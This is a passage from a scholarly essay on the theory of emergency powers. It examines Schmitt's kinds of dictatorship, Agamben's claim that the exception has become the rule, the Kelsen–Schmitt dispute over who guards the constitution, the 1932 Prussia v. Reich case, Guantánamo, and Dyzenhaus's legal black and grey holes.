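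According to the essay, however, the president could not use Article 48 to abolish the constitution, amend it or turn the republic into a monarchy. Nor could he treat the constitution's own institutions as a threat to public order, because the constitution defined what public order was.

The president also had to preserve what Schmitt called an organisational minimum, the institutions without which Article 48 could not work. These were the presidency, the Reichstag, and a Reich government that had the Reichstag's confidence and countersigned the president's measures. The president could not extend his own term, postpone an election beyond the sixty days the constitution allowed, interfere with the right to vote, or cancel the deputies' free rail travel to save money.

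Finally, the president could take only "measures", Schmitt's term for acts whose content depended on the situation. The president could not pass judgment in a court case, declare war, enact a budget or rewrite the law of inheritance. Hindenburg's finance decree of July 1930 came close to exceeding this limit and may have exceeded it.

These limits show that Schmitt did not simply want the president to do as he liked. But Schmitt also let the president decide, if need be, what free elections required in a given case. If elections became impossible or the Reichstag could not meet, Schmitt thought an unwritten emergency law would apply in place of Article 48. The limits were therefore weakest in the worst emergencies. Schmitt knew the arrangement was unsatisfactory and called it a stopgap until the Reichstag passed the promised statute on the details. He warned that putting off the statute indefinitely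 could destroy the constitution.

### Did Schmitt abandon the distinction?

McCormick (2009), in *Emergency Powers*, finds a sharp change between *Dictatorship* and *Political Theology*. In the first book, the dictator holds a limited, temporary office and restores a legal order that Schmitt presents as worth restoring. In the second, on McCormick's reading, a potentially all-powerful sovereign rules personally and has to rescue the constitution from both the crisis and its own lifeless procedures. In a later chapter, *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy*, in Baehr and Richter (2013), McCormick argues that the change begins at the end of *Dictatorship* itself, where Schmitt starts to confuse dictatorship with Caesarism, the rule of one popular leader.

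The legal scholar Ulrich Preuß takes a similar view in Meierhenrich and Simons (2016), *The Oxford Handbook of Carl Schmitt*. In the first of Schmitt's two books, the existing law defines the normal conditions that the dictator must restore. In the second, the sovereign's decision defines what is normal. Preuß also argues that the presidential dictatorship Schmitt supported in 1932 was his model for governing Germany in ordinary times too. If that is right, Schmitt no longer required dictatorship to be temporary, which was what had made commissarial dictatorship tolerable.

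The case for continuity between *Dictatorship* and *Political Theology* starts from a gap in the later book. Schmitt accepted that a modern constitution could claim legitimacy only from the people, but the people can normally act only through constitutional rules, so it is unclear how they could be sovereign in his sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the answer in *Dictatorship*, where a sovereign dictator decides on the exception in the people's name. On this reading, the sovereign dictator is the democratic form of the sovereign in *Political Theology*.

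The texts offer some support. Schmitt had already argued in *Dictatorship* that every legal norm presupposes a normal situation, so the argument was not new in 1922. He also kept the distinction afterwards. In the 1924 essay, which depends on it, he declares, "Either sovereign dictatorship or constitution; the one excludes the other." He again defined the two kinds side by side in a 1926 encyclopedia article, which the translators of *Dictatorship* quote in their introduction.

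Schmitt did not abandon the distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship, but McCormick is right that *Political Theology* leaves little room for it. A Roman dictator decided how to deal with an emergency after others had decided that there was one. Schmitt's sovereign decides both questions and has no superior. A commissarial dictator can still exist under such a sovereign, as he did under an absolute king, but his limits last only as long as the sovereign wants them to. The limits are more secure in the 1924 essay, because they come from the constitution and bind the president himself.

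### What a liberal can take from it

The distinction lets liberals accept emergency power without accepting Schmitt's sovereign. A constitution can let an official do what the law normally forbids if somebody else appoints him, his task has an end and he cannot rewrite the constitution. McCormick reads *Dictatorship* as a warning that liberals who treat every dictator as a tyrant may have no such office ready when they need one. The warning is reasonable and does not depend on the strong claim.

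Some cases fall outside both kinds of dictatorship. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* suggests that Locke's prerogative complicates the distinction between them. Locke's executive may act against the law without a special appointment, but gains no right to replace the constitution.

Sovereign dictatorship offers a liberal much less. The National Interest's *Carl Schmitt's War on Liberalism* objects that in early modern social-contract theory, even a people making a revolution had to respect natural law and was expected to act through bodies such as constitutional conventions. Schmitt removes the first restriction and weakens the second, because a convention that speaks for a people with no will of its own can hardly be contradicted. A liberal may accept that a new constitution sometimes has to begin outside the old one, as the Weimar constitution did, without accepting that its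 makers have unlimited power until it takes effect.

Even commissarial dictatorship protects institutions better than people. *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* argues that Schmitt's later plan to make the president the constitution's guardian gave individuals and minorities too little protection. The 1924 limits have the same fault, since they secured the deputies' railway passes but would not have protected the inhabitants of a rebellious city from poison gas. A liberal would have to add a ban on doing certain things to anyone, whatever the emergency.

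None of these limits helps much if the dictator alone judges whether he has kept to them, which is why Hobbes's question about assembly matters so much. The Weimar constitution was weak on this point. Schmitt himself pointed out in 1924 that once the president had dissolved the Reichstag, no other body could demand the repeal of emergency measures until a new Reichstag met. Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree during such an interval.

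## Agamben's claim that the exception has become the rule

Because Hitler's regime never lifted the Reichstag Fire Decree, Giorgio Agamben concludes that the Third Reich was, in legal terms, a twelve-year state of exception. He thinks something similar has since happened, more quietly, in democracies. Schmitt's commissarial dictator suspended the law so that ordinary legal life could resume, but on Agamben's account governments now routinely rule by emergency measures and it no longer does.

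Agamben develops the argument in two books. In *Homo Sacer* (1998; Italian original 1995), he explains how sovereign power takes hold of human life by deciding whom the law will not protect. In *State of Exception* (2005; Italian original 2003), he adds a history of emergency powers and argues that they have become a normal technique of government. He accepts Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as a good description of power, but he wants to be rid of sovereignty.

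### A vocabulary for suspended law

Lawyers usually separate questions of law from questions of fact. A court finds out what a soldier did and then asks whether the law allowed it. Agamben thinks the state of exception creates a zone in which nobody can separate the two. Suppose a government under martial law tells soldiers to do whatever security requires, and a soldier at a checkpoint seizes a van. There is no longer a rule about seizing vans by which to judge this, so the seizure itself settles what security required. Yet the driver is still subject to the law, since he can neither resist the soldier nor sue him. *Gigantomachy Concerning a Void* (Malabed, 2025), an essay on martial law in the Philippines, quotes Agamben: "The rule applies to the exception in no longer applying, in withdrawing from it."

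"Force of law" is a technical term for the status of decrees, which officials must treat like statutes although no parliament has passed them. Agamben uses the term more broadly. In an emergency, he argues, statutes may stay on the books while nobody applies them, and orders that are not law acquire the force that the statutes have lost. He prints the phrase with "law" crossed out. His example is Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and who kept repeating at his trial that the Führer's words had the force of law. Officials let Hitler's spoken orders override the criminal code, although no legislature had passed them.

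Agamben takes his historical model from the Roman Republic, but he thinks Schmitt was wrong to choose the dictatorship and uses the *iustitium*, a standstill of the law, instead. The word is formed like *solstitium*, the solstice, when the sun seems to stand still. When the Senate believed that the Republic was in danger, it could call on the consuls to do whatever was needed to save it, and a magistrate might then proclaim a iustitium. Unlike a dictatorship, this created no new office. It suspended the laws that normally restrained the magistrates, and in an extreme case private citizens could act too. Agamben holds that someone who killed an enemy of the state during a iustitium neither carried out the law nor broke it. In his view, the killing was a bare fact, and how people judged it afterwards depended on circumstances.

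Agamben infers that modern emergency rule descends from this legal vacuum and not from dictatorship, so that Hitler was not, strictly speaking, a dictator. Hitler took office legally and left the Weimar constitution standing while he governed around it. This inference neatly avoids the difficulty of fitting him into either of Schmitt's types of dictatorship. The Roman evidence is less tidy. In 63 BC, after the Senate had passed an emergency decree of this kind, the consul Cicero had five conspirators put to death without trial. Five years later, a law against anyone who had killed citizens without trial drove him into exile. The Romans soon called him back, but they had been arguing about whether he had acted lawfully, which would make little sense if the law had been suspended.

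*Homo sacer*, or "sacred man", is a figure from Roman law. According to the grammarian Festus, he was a man whom the people had judged for a crime. Nobody was allowed to sacrifice him to the gods, but whoever killed him was not guilty of murder. Agamben calls a life in this position bare life. The law itself has exposed the man to being killed, which makes his position different from simply living in a place without law. Agamben's main modern example is the Nazi practice of stripping Jews of their citizenship before sending them to the death camps, so that they no longer legally belonged to any state.

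Agamben defines a camp as a place where the state of exception has become permanent. Because the definition is based on legal structure rather than on what the guards do, his examples vary widely. They include Auschwitz, a stadium in Bari where the Italian police held Albanian migrants in 1991 before sending them home, and the zones in French airports where asylum seekers could wait four days before a judge had to look at their case. They may come to no harm there, but Agamben argues that for those four days their safety depends on the decency of the police.

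### What Agamben takes from Benjamin

The phrase about the exception becoming the rule comes from Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic who killed himself in 1940 while fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth of his theses on the concept of history, written that year, he says the tradition of the oppressed teaches us that the state of emergency we live in is the rule. He was writing against people on the left who believed in steady progress and so were astonished that fascism was still possible. He added that fascism's opponents should bring about a "real" state of emergency.

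Malabed gives the example of the Philippines, where Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972. According to Malabed, the poor had long lived with the kind of violence that followed, and martial law extended it to the middle class and the elite. Whether a measure counts as an exception therefore depends partly on whom the police were already treating that way.

In his 1921 essay on violence, Benjamin distinguishes violence that makes law, as when a victorious army imposes a new order, from violence that preserves law, as when the state punishes a criminal. He thought the police did both, because they also step in "for security reasons" where the legal position is unclear. Both kinds keep the cycle of law and force going. Benjamin wanted something that would break the cycle by deposing law without putting new law in its place. One of his models was a general strike meant to abolish the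 state, not just to win higher wages from it.

Agamben reads *Political Theology* as Schmitt's reply to Benjamin's essay. Schmitt's sovereign steps outside the law by suspending it, so even the most lawless act of the state keeps a connection with the legal order. Benjamin wanted to cut that connection. In his 1928 book on German baroque drama, he then described princes who must prevent the exception but prove incapable of deciding anything. According to Malabed, Schmitt gives the sovereign a monopoly on deciding the exception, while for Benjamin the exception lies outside the law and the sovereign can only try to exclude it.

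The evidence for this exchange is uneven. Benjamin cited Schmitt in his book on drama and wrote to him about it in 1930, but Agamben is conjecturing when he says that Schmitt was answering Benjamin's 1921 essay. Whether or not he is right, the two men differ. Schmitt needs the exception to end, because law has to apply again afterwards. Benjamin saw no normal state to go back to. Agamben follows Benjamin, so he does not propose better emergency laws. He wants a politics that no longer ties violence to law, but he says very little about what its institutions would be.

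### Three claims in one slogan

Agamben makes three claims when he says that the exception has become the rule: that governments use emergency measures more often than they used to, that techniques first used in emergencies pass into ordinary law, and that all Western law has rested on the exception from the start. He moves freely between these claims, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

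Agamben's history mainly concerns how often governments use emergency powers, and its turning point is the First World War. In August 1914 France's president put the whole country under a state of siege that lasted until October 1919. The parliament of neutral Switzerland gave its government unlimited power to protect the country. In 1920 Britain followed its wartime emergency legislation with a peacetime law that the government could use against strikes. Germany had Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution. In the United States, Franklin Roosevelt asked in 1933 for powers against the Depression as great as those he would need against an invader, and in 1942 his administration began interning some 110,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Agamben's last example is George W. Bush's military order of November 2001.

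The American record supports the general direction of Agamben's claim. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a study for the US Congressional Research Service (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024), describes the growth of government by emergency power as common to twentieth-century liberal democracies. It also recounts that congressional committees discovered in the 1970s that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

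Presidents renew national emergencies. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports an official count of 30 in effect in February 2019. In their update of 1 September 2025, Casey and colleagues counted 46 under the economic powers act alone, the latest official figure, up from 39 in January 2024. The total was higher because some emergencies do not rest on that act. One of these is the emergency Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Donald Trump renewed it in September 2026, the 25th year in a row it had been renewed, according to *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026). *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (Brennan Center, 2026) also lists a 1980 emergency concerning Iran that apparently no president has renewed or ended.

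The number of emergencies in force can also fall. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026) notes that the second Trump administration ended the emergencies over Ethiopia, Hong Kong and the West Bank. The administration has also declared new ones, including one over the electricity grid in August 2026.

These numbers are poor evidence that Americans live under suspended law. Most of the emergencies exist so that the president can impose economic sanctions, typically on foreigners. The count also omits the largest emergency in the country's history. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln blockaded the southern ports and enlarged the army before Congress had met, without the formal steps presidents follow today. Early presidents often acted first, at the risk of impeachment or a lawsuit, and asked Congress to approve afterwards. Twentieth-century Congresses instead granted powers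 in advance, which presidents could activate by declaration. The number of declarations could therefore rise without any increase in the use of extraordinary power. A better test would measure how many people lost which rights, and for how long.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, comes closer to measuring domestic government by excluding orders under the economic powers act. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many of the remaining emergency orders as any other president this century issued in his whole time in office. The measure is crude, since it picks out orders containing the word "emergency", but one of Diamond's examples shows ordinary energy policy carried out under an emergency. Officials used an energy emergency to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews while the administration was blocking wind farms.

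The claim that emergency techniques pass into ordinary law is the best supported, and it is easy to test by checking whether a particular power outlives the danger. France ended a two-year state of emergency in November 2017, just after parliament had passed a permanent law with modified versions of the emergency powers to search homes and restrict suspects' movements. Agamben's own example is Italy, where governments came to legislate routinely through decrees meant for urgent cases. Malabed's explanation is that liberals who fear Schmitt's absolute sovereign write his powers into statutes so that courts can supervise them, which makes the powers respectable and easier to use.

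But some emergency powers do lapse. A 1970 act that let the president control wages and prices expired in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Moving emergency powers into permanent law is not always sinister either. *National Emergency Powers* notes that the American government has long handled natural disasters through standing programmes without disrupting the constitution. Lawmakers learned what floods and fires require and wrote rules for them, as they should. Showing that such a move is harmful requires examining the power itself and who can challenge its use.

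To show that Western law has always rested on the exception, Agamben needs an argument that no legal order can exist without the power to suspend itself, since no count of emergencies could establish this. He argues that law holds power over life by being able to abandon it, as it abandoned homo sacer. That figure comes from one short entry in Festus, which is a slender basis for a theory of all Western law. The US Constitution looks like a counterexample, since it allows only one of its protections to be suspended, habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention. Agamben could answer that Lincoln went beyond the text anyway. But if both an emergency clause and a president who acts without one confirm the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it.

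Agamben's history is also in tension with his theory. If law has always rested on the exception, it did so in quiet centuries too, so the growth of emergency government since 1914 cannot show that it does. Agamben answers that a once hidden foundation has now come into the open. This answer is consistent, but accepting it requires already believing that law has this foundation.

### Guantánamo

Bush's order of 13 November 2001 allowed the government to detain non-citizens suspected of terrorism indefinitely and to try them before military commissions. Agamben thought the order was new because it erased the detainee's legal status altogether. The administration treated the men it captured in Afghanistan neither as prisoners of war nor as people accused of a crime under American law. From January 2002 it held many of them at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where it expected American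 courts to have no jurisdiction. Agamben took these detainees as the clearest living example of bare life. MERIP's *The Guantanamo Black Hole* (2004) quotes Dennis Hastert, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, using much the same terms: "we are dealing with the exception here".

In *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, the legal scholar Fleur Johns (2005) takes the opposite view of Guantánamo from Agamben's. She attributes the prisoners' plight to "elaborate regulatory efforts by a range of legal authorities" (also quoted in NGV's *The Black Flag*). Lawyers drafted categories of combatant, tribunals sorted prisoners into them, and review boards reconsidered each case every year. Officials could feel that they were only following procedure, so nobody had to face the decision as their own. Schmitt's exception requires a person who decides, and in Johns's view the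 rules at Guantánamo removed the experience of deciding, along with the sense of responsibility that might have come with it.

Agamben can reply that he claimed only that the law in a camp holds people without protecting them, not that a camp has no rules. A tribunal that can classify a man but leaves him in his cell fits that claim. MERIP similarly describes the prisoners as both inside and outside the rule of law, and Franks (2013), in *Guantanamo Forever*, places the camps between the rule of law and utter lawlessness. *The Least Worst Place* argues that the Bush administration created a state of exception in Agamben's sense, but it also describes how habeas corpus slowly came to apply there.

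The Guantánamo detainees' slow progress in the courts is a bigger problem for Agamben than the camp's paperwork. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the detainees could challenge their detention, in 2006 that the military commissions as then constituted were illegal, and in 2008 that the constitutional right to habeas corpus reached the base. Many men stayed locked up for years afterwards, so the rulings had less practical effect than they seemed to promise, but detainees with no legal status could not have won these cases. Agamben's description fits the camp of 2002 much better than the camp of 2008, and Johns explains better how detention continued once the courts were involved. Her account also supports his claim about techniques passing into ordinary law, since it shows officials turning an emergency measure into routine.

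### Unlike cases, and better and worse ones

Critics also object that Agamben's history groups together cases that have little in common. The French parliament confirmed the state of siege in 1914, and it ended after the war. Roosevelt's emergency programmes against the Depression rested largely on acts of Congress, and voters could have removed him. Nobody in Germany could lift the Reichstag Fire Decree against Hitler's will. Agamben has defended his method by saying he uses the camp and homo sacer as paradigms, single examples that make a wider pattern visible, and does not claim that everything in the pattern is equivalent. This reasonably justifies comparing the cases, but it does not support the claim that the exception has become more common, because counting cases requires first deciding that they are cases of the same thing.

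A related complaint is that the theory gives no way to tell better emergency government from worse. *States don't really mind their citizens dying* (Bull 2004) reports that Agamben gave up an academic visit to the United States in 2004 because he would have had to give his fingerprints. In *Le Monde* he compared the practice to the tattooing of prisoners at Auschwitz, and he later argued similarly about the measures against COVID-19. Fingerprinting and tattooing both register people by their bodies, but the comparison does not help a legislator decide how long the state may keep a traveller's fingerprints or who may see them.

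The best reply on Agamben's behalf is that mild measures prepare the way for harsh ones. He points out that Social Democrats, not Nazis, set up the first camps in Germany, when they interned thousands of Communists in 1923 under a form of "protective custody" that the Nazis later used on a far larger scale. Locke gave a similar warning about the precedents that good princes leave. But acting on this warning requires knowing which features make a mild measure dangerous, and Agamben sometimes identifies them. To show what was new in Bush's order, he contrasts it with the Patriot Act of the previous month, which required the government to release a foreign suspect within seven days unless it brought criminal charges or started deportation proceedings. His theory otherwise gives little weight to legal safeguards like this seven-day limit.

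## The legal reply: Kelsen, Heller and Dyzenhaus

Lawyers have based their answer to Schmitt on safeguards like the Patriot Act's seven-day limit on detention. They accept the weak claim that no legislature can list every emergency in advance, but they deny that whoever acts in one must be above the law. The basic argument comes from Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist whom Schmitt attacked in *Political Theology*. Hermann Heller, a German Social Democrat, and later David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher in Toronto, thought Kelsen's version was too thin and tried to strengthen it.

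### Rules about who decides

Schmitt had argued that no rule determines who interprets it, so someone prior to the rules must have the final say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument works only if all legal rules are material norms, which are rules about what to do. Modern legal systems also contain norms of competence, which determine who decides. For example, a statute on the courts, rather than contract law, determines which judge hears a contract dispute.

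The same device can cover emergencies. Suppose that in the payment failure described earlier, the constitution lets the president take any necessary measures in a grave danger. A constitutional court must rule within five days on whether the danger is grave, parliament can cancel any measure by a simple majority, and every measure lapses after thirty days. Even though the drafters never thought about banks, these rules determine who settles each dispute that the payment failure causes. None of the three bodies is sovereign in Schmitt's sense, because each holds a power that the constitution gave it and that another body can check. As Schmitt said, the court's ruling binds people even if it is wrong, but the court has the last word only on whether the danger is grave.

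The court's competence to decide comes from another norm, which a higher norm authorises in turn. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, explains that for Kelsen this chain ends in a basic norm, which jurists have to assume because there is nothing above it to make it valid. Schmitt would end the chain in a decision instead. They disagree about where a first constitution gets its authority, but this does not show that anyone stands above the constitution once it is working.

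Schmitt answers that norms of competence are still norms, and no norm applies to chaos. But norms of competence need much less normality than material norms do. The law on debts presupposes working banks, whereas a rule that parliament may cancel a decree presupposes only that enough deputies can meet and that officials will learn of the vote. In the payment failure, the banks stop working, but deputies can still meet and officials will still learn of the vote. A war or an earthquake might stop the deputies from meeting too, and drafters can prepare for that by naming a smaller committee to act in their place. The Reichstag could not cancel the Fire Decree in February 1933 because it had been dissolved, not because of chaos.

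The answer from normality therefore supports the weak claim. It would save the strong claim only if every competent body and every substitute had stopped functioning, and by then little would remain of the state that the sovereign was supposed to rescue. If Schmitt appeals to legitimacy instead, as he does in the encyclopedia's account, he is no longer arguing that the norms cannot apply.

### The guardian of the constitution

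People can agree that emergency measures should be reviewed and still disagree about who should review them. Between 1929 and 1931, Kelsen argued that the "guardian of the constitution" should be a constitutional court, while Schmitt argued that it should be the president.

According to Vinx in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, Kelsen helped draft the Austrian constitution of 1920 and served until 1929 on Austria's constitutional court, which could strike down statutes. Germany had only the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal in Leipzig that met when needed to settle disputes such as those between the Reich and the states.

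Kelsen (1929), in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, rejected the usual contrast between making law and applying it. A parliament that passes a statute makes law, but it also applies the constitution, which sets out how to pass one. A judge applies the statute but also makes a binding norm for the parties. Discretion shrinks on the way down from constitution to judgment but never quite disappears. If a court can check whether an official has followed a statute, it can check in the same way whether parliament has followed the constitution. Kelsen expressly argued that emergency decrees need the same control, because they rest directly on the constitution, with no statute in between, and so can violate it directly.

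Kelsen expected politics to influence constitutional judges. He suggested that parliament might fill some of the court's seats in proportion to party strength, which would make party influence open and leave the expert members freer to think about law. He also warned drafters of constitutions against vague words such as "justice", which would give the court too much power.

Górnisiewicz (2021), in *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution*, reconstructs Schmitt's reply. A criminal court applies existing rules to facts. Constitutional provisions, however, may conflict with one another and are often unclear compromises between hostile parties. Whoever settles what they mean is making constitutional law, and a court that does this becomes a political body whose members voters cannot easily remove. Courts also act late, while a president is always available. Schmitt also rejected parliament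 as the guardian, because he thought the parties had divided it among themselves. He hoped that a president elected by the whole people would be a neutral power above the parties, as some nineteenth-century theorists had wanted a constitutional monarch to be.

Kelsen answered in 1931 that nobody should be judge in his own cause. The fiercest constitutional disputes of the time concerned Article 48, and the president issued the decrees under it. An elected president also owes his office to the parties that backed him, so he is unlikely to be neutral. Kelsen then used Schmitt's own early work against him. Schmitt had shown in a 1912 book that every court judgment contains an element of pure decision. If so, a constitutional ruling is more political than an ordinary one only in degree. Kelsen added that a judge's work begins when the meaning of a rule is in doubt, since otherwise court disputes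 would only be about facts.

Kelsen had the stronger argument in this exchange. Both men accepted that constitutional judges make political choices, but it doesn't follow that the president should make them instead, least of all about his own decrees. Schmitt's point about speed is a good reason to let the president act first, but not to stop a court from ruling a week later. However, Kelsen had much more to say about which body should decide than about what it should decide, and within two years a real case exposed this weakness.

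### Prussia against the Reich

Prussia contained almost two-thirds of Germany's population, and a coalition led by the Social Democrats governed it. On 12 April 1932, shortly before an election, the coalition changed the parliament's rules so that a new prime minister would need an absolute majority. The Nazis then became the largest party, but the Communists would support neither them nor the coalition, so nobody could win the required majority. The Social Democrat Otto Braun and his ministers stayed on as caretakers.

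In June the Reich government under Papen lifted a ban on the SA and forbade the states to impose their own. Street fighting killed 99 people, 17 of them on a single Sunday in Altona, near Hamburg. Hindenburg had already signed a decree under Article 48 that let Papen take over Prussia, and Papen held it until the violence gave him a pretext. On 20 July he removed Braun's ministers and became commissioner for Prussia. The ministers considered armed resistance, but they expected to lose and were committed to legality, so they went to the Staatsgerichtshof. Bavaria and Baden, which had reason to fear for their own independence, also brought claims.

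Schmitt was one of the Reich's lawyers and, according to Scheuerman's *The End of Law* (2020), had already served as a legal adviser to the emergency governments. Arnold Brecht, a senior official, spoke for the Prussian government, and Heller represented the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament. Kelsen did not appear, but he wrote a long analysis of the judgment.

In his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich* (1932), Schmitt agreed that the court was the guardian of the constitution in judicial matters. But he said that a constitution also needs political decisions, and that the president was its guardian in those. Hindenburg had given Prussia a new government under Article 48, so Schmitt argued that this government now represented Prussia and that the dismissed ministers could not appeal to the state's independence. He compared them to a fox put in charge of a henhouse who invokes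 the independence of the garden when someone tries to remove him. Dyzenhaus objects that this begs the question, because the ministers had lost the right to speak for Prussia only if their removal was constitutional, which was what the court had to decide.

Schmitt told the judges that Article 48 gave the president this power, to be used at his discretion "within certain boundaries", and that the new Prussian government had a "good and solid legal basis". He did not tell them that the president stood above the law. An advocate naturally speaks in terms that a court can accept, but this is still an argument from a norm of competence, and having made it, Schmitt had little ground to object if the judges asked where the boundaries were.

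Heller argued that an unlimited competence is a contradiction, because the constitution that grants a power also limits it. When the court's president, Erwin Bumke, asked whether he denied that public order had been disturbed, Heller replied that it had been disturbed in Germany since 1914. He argued that the judges had to ask whether the disturbance was serious enough to justify this measure, and whether Prussia had been willing and able to deal with it. If Prussia had been, the Reich had no reason to intervene, let alone remove a whole government while leaving other states alone. Heller also alleged that Papen had arranged the takeover with the Nazis, which would make it an abuse of power. He warned the judges that if they upheld the decree, they would be accepting that Social Democrats in office were a danger to public order.

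On 25 October the court ruled partly for each side. It rejected the Reich's claim, under the first paragraph of Article 48, that Prussia had neglected its duties. It also held that the Reich could not permanently depose the ministers, who kept the right to represent Prussia in its own parliament and in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states. But under the second paragraph it let Papen temporarily keep control of the police and the entire administration.

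The judges reasoned that Germany had plainly been on the verge of civil war, so they did not have to say whether they could review the president's judgment that there was an emergency. They considered it irrelevant whether the Reich government had helped to cause the disorder. They found the alleged deal with the Nazis unproved and said that, even if it existed, it would not show that the decree had an aim other than restoring order. They let the president decide how far his measures should go. Press Association's *Prussian Dictatorship*, a newspaper report cabled from Leipzig that day, concluded that the ruling had laid the legal foundations for "three distinct governments side by side".

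Schmitt thought that the court should never have reviewed the substance of the decree. Vinx sees the ruling as an attempted compromise that satisfied nobody, although it did prevent the president from using Article 48 to abolish federalism permanently. Dyzenhaus considers the limits that the court upheld an almost empty shell. The practical result supports him, since Papen kept control of the Prussian state, and when Hitler became chancellor three months later, Göring took over as its commissioner.

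Kelsen thought the court was right to claim jurisdiction but that its reasoning was incoherent. The court gave no principled ground for enforcing some limits and not others, did not say which parts of the decree were void, and left the ministers with rights they could not use, because the Reich's officials were running their departments. Kelsen nevertheless put most of the blame on the constitution, which had not set up a proper constitutional court. The Reichstag had also never passed the promised statute on Article 48. Without it, he concluded, a very broad reading of the president's powers was as legally permissible as a narrow one.

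Dyzenhaus thinks this conclusion concedes far too much to Schmitt. If the law settles only who decides, and a ruling for either side would have been equally lawful, Kelsen has no legal ground for saying that the court went wrong. This criticism of Kelsen is fair, but it doesn't rescue the strong claim. Judges with wide discretion still hold that discretion under a norm, and a president who loses before them has a legal duty to comply.

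### Black holes and grey holes

Heller's remedy was to add principles to the procedures. He held that enacted rules make sense only in light of fundamental principles of law, such as equality before the law. Legislators and judges have to give these principles definite content, and although people will disagree about it, some answers are better than others. On this view, the Leipzig judges could have ruled, as a matter of law, that a power to restore order does not include removing a political opponent from office.

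Dyzenhaus builds on the same idea in *The Constitution of Law*. He regards the rule of law as a project in which judges play an important role, but he thinks it also needs the legislature and the executive. Legislators can write meaningful review into an emergency statute. Officials can hear the people they intend to detain and give them reasons. Judges can interpret a vaguely worded power on the assumption that parliament did not mean to abandon basic principles.

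A British case shows how judges can enforce legal limits during an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the government declared an emergency, and Parliament let it detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 eight of the nine judges who heard the case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found this incompatible with human rights. Most of them accepted that there was an emergency. Their main objection was that the power applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same threat.

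Dyzenhaus distinguishes two results when this project fails. A legal black hole is a space in which no law controls what officials do. The standard example is the Guantánamo Bay prison camp in 2002. The British judge Johan Steyn used the phrase "legal black hole" in the title of a 2004 article on Guantánamo, which *Legal Holes* (2009) cites as one source of this vocabulary. A grey hole contains some legal controls, but they are so weak that the government can do more or less as it pleases. By this definition, the Leipzig judgment left a grey hole in Prussia, and the military tribunals that began reviewing the Guantánamo prisoners' status in 2004 created another. The prisoners had no lawyers before these tribunals and could not see classified evidence, and the officers presumed that the government's evidence was accurate.

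Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse than black ones, because a little procedure makes lawless treatment look lawful. Guantánamo suggests that they are not always worse. The tribunals there gave the prisoners' lawyers a procedure to challenge, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that these hearings, with the limited review available afterwards, were not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus. A grey hole is probably most dangerous when no higher body can examine it, as in Prussia. The American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule replies in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that both kinds of hole are inevitable.

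### Lazar on the weight of norms

Heller and Dyzenhaus still have to explain how the same principles can permit measures in an emergency that they forbid at other times. In the first chapter of a volume on emergency powers edited by Gerstle and Isaac (2020), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that an emergency changes the weight of ordinary norms rather than suspending them. Safety already counts in normal times, which is why liberal states have speed limits and building codes, and liberty still counts in an emergency.

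Locke's example of the house pulled down to stop a fire shows the difference between outweighing a right and suspending it. If the emergency suspended the owner's right altogether, his neighbours could take his furniture as well. But their safety only outweighs his right, so they should not pull down two houses if one is enough, and they may well owe him compensation.

Lazar's account describes most emergency measures better than Schmitt's does, and it explains why people who agree that there is a danger still argue about whether a curfew is excessive. But a frightened government can persuade itself that safety outweighs almost anything, so a constitution may do better to ban torture outright than to let officials weigh it. Schmitt would call whoever does the weighing the sovereign, but that would be true only if nobody else could review the result. Lazar's account therefore needs Kelsen's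 procedures, which need principles just as much.

### Whether anyone obeys

A norm of competence binds in practice only if people obey it, and no further norm can guarantee that they will. Kelsen knew this, and in his theory a legal order is valid only as long as people by and large comply with it.

The Weimar constitution made the problem worse, because Article 19 made the president responsible for executing the Staatsgerichtshof's judgments. If Prussia had won outright, Hindenburg would have had to enforce the ruling against his own chancellor. Dyzenhaus concedes that such a ruling might have had little direct effect, since the Reich had had three months to dismantle Prussia's republican institutions. But he argues that Papen and Hindenburg were anxious to appear to be acting within the law. A defeat would have damaged that appearance and made Hitler's claim to have taken power legally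 look more doubtful. This is plausible, but nobody can know whether a defeat would have changed what happened in 1933.

The British judges of 2004 had even less formal power, because they could declare the detention statute incompatible with human rights but could not annul it. Parliament still replaced it within months. The difference from Germany had more to do with what politicians and officials were used to accepting than with the wording of either constitution.

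This gap does not support Schmitt's position, because his sovereign depends on obedience as much as a court does. If soldiers ignore a court's order to release a prisoner, the court has failed to protect him, but the soldiers have still broken the law, and a later court can punish them. On the strong claim, a sovereign who had ordered the soldiers to keep holding the prisoner would have broken no law.

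## The view that politics, not law, restrains emergency government

A court cannot force soldiers or officials to obey it, so its power in an emergency depends partly on politics. The American law professors Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Adrian Vermeule of Harvard go much further, arguing that in a modern crisis politics restrains the executive and the law hardly does. They credit Schmitt with seeing why, but unlike him they argue that liberal democracy is compatible with this.

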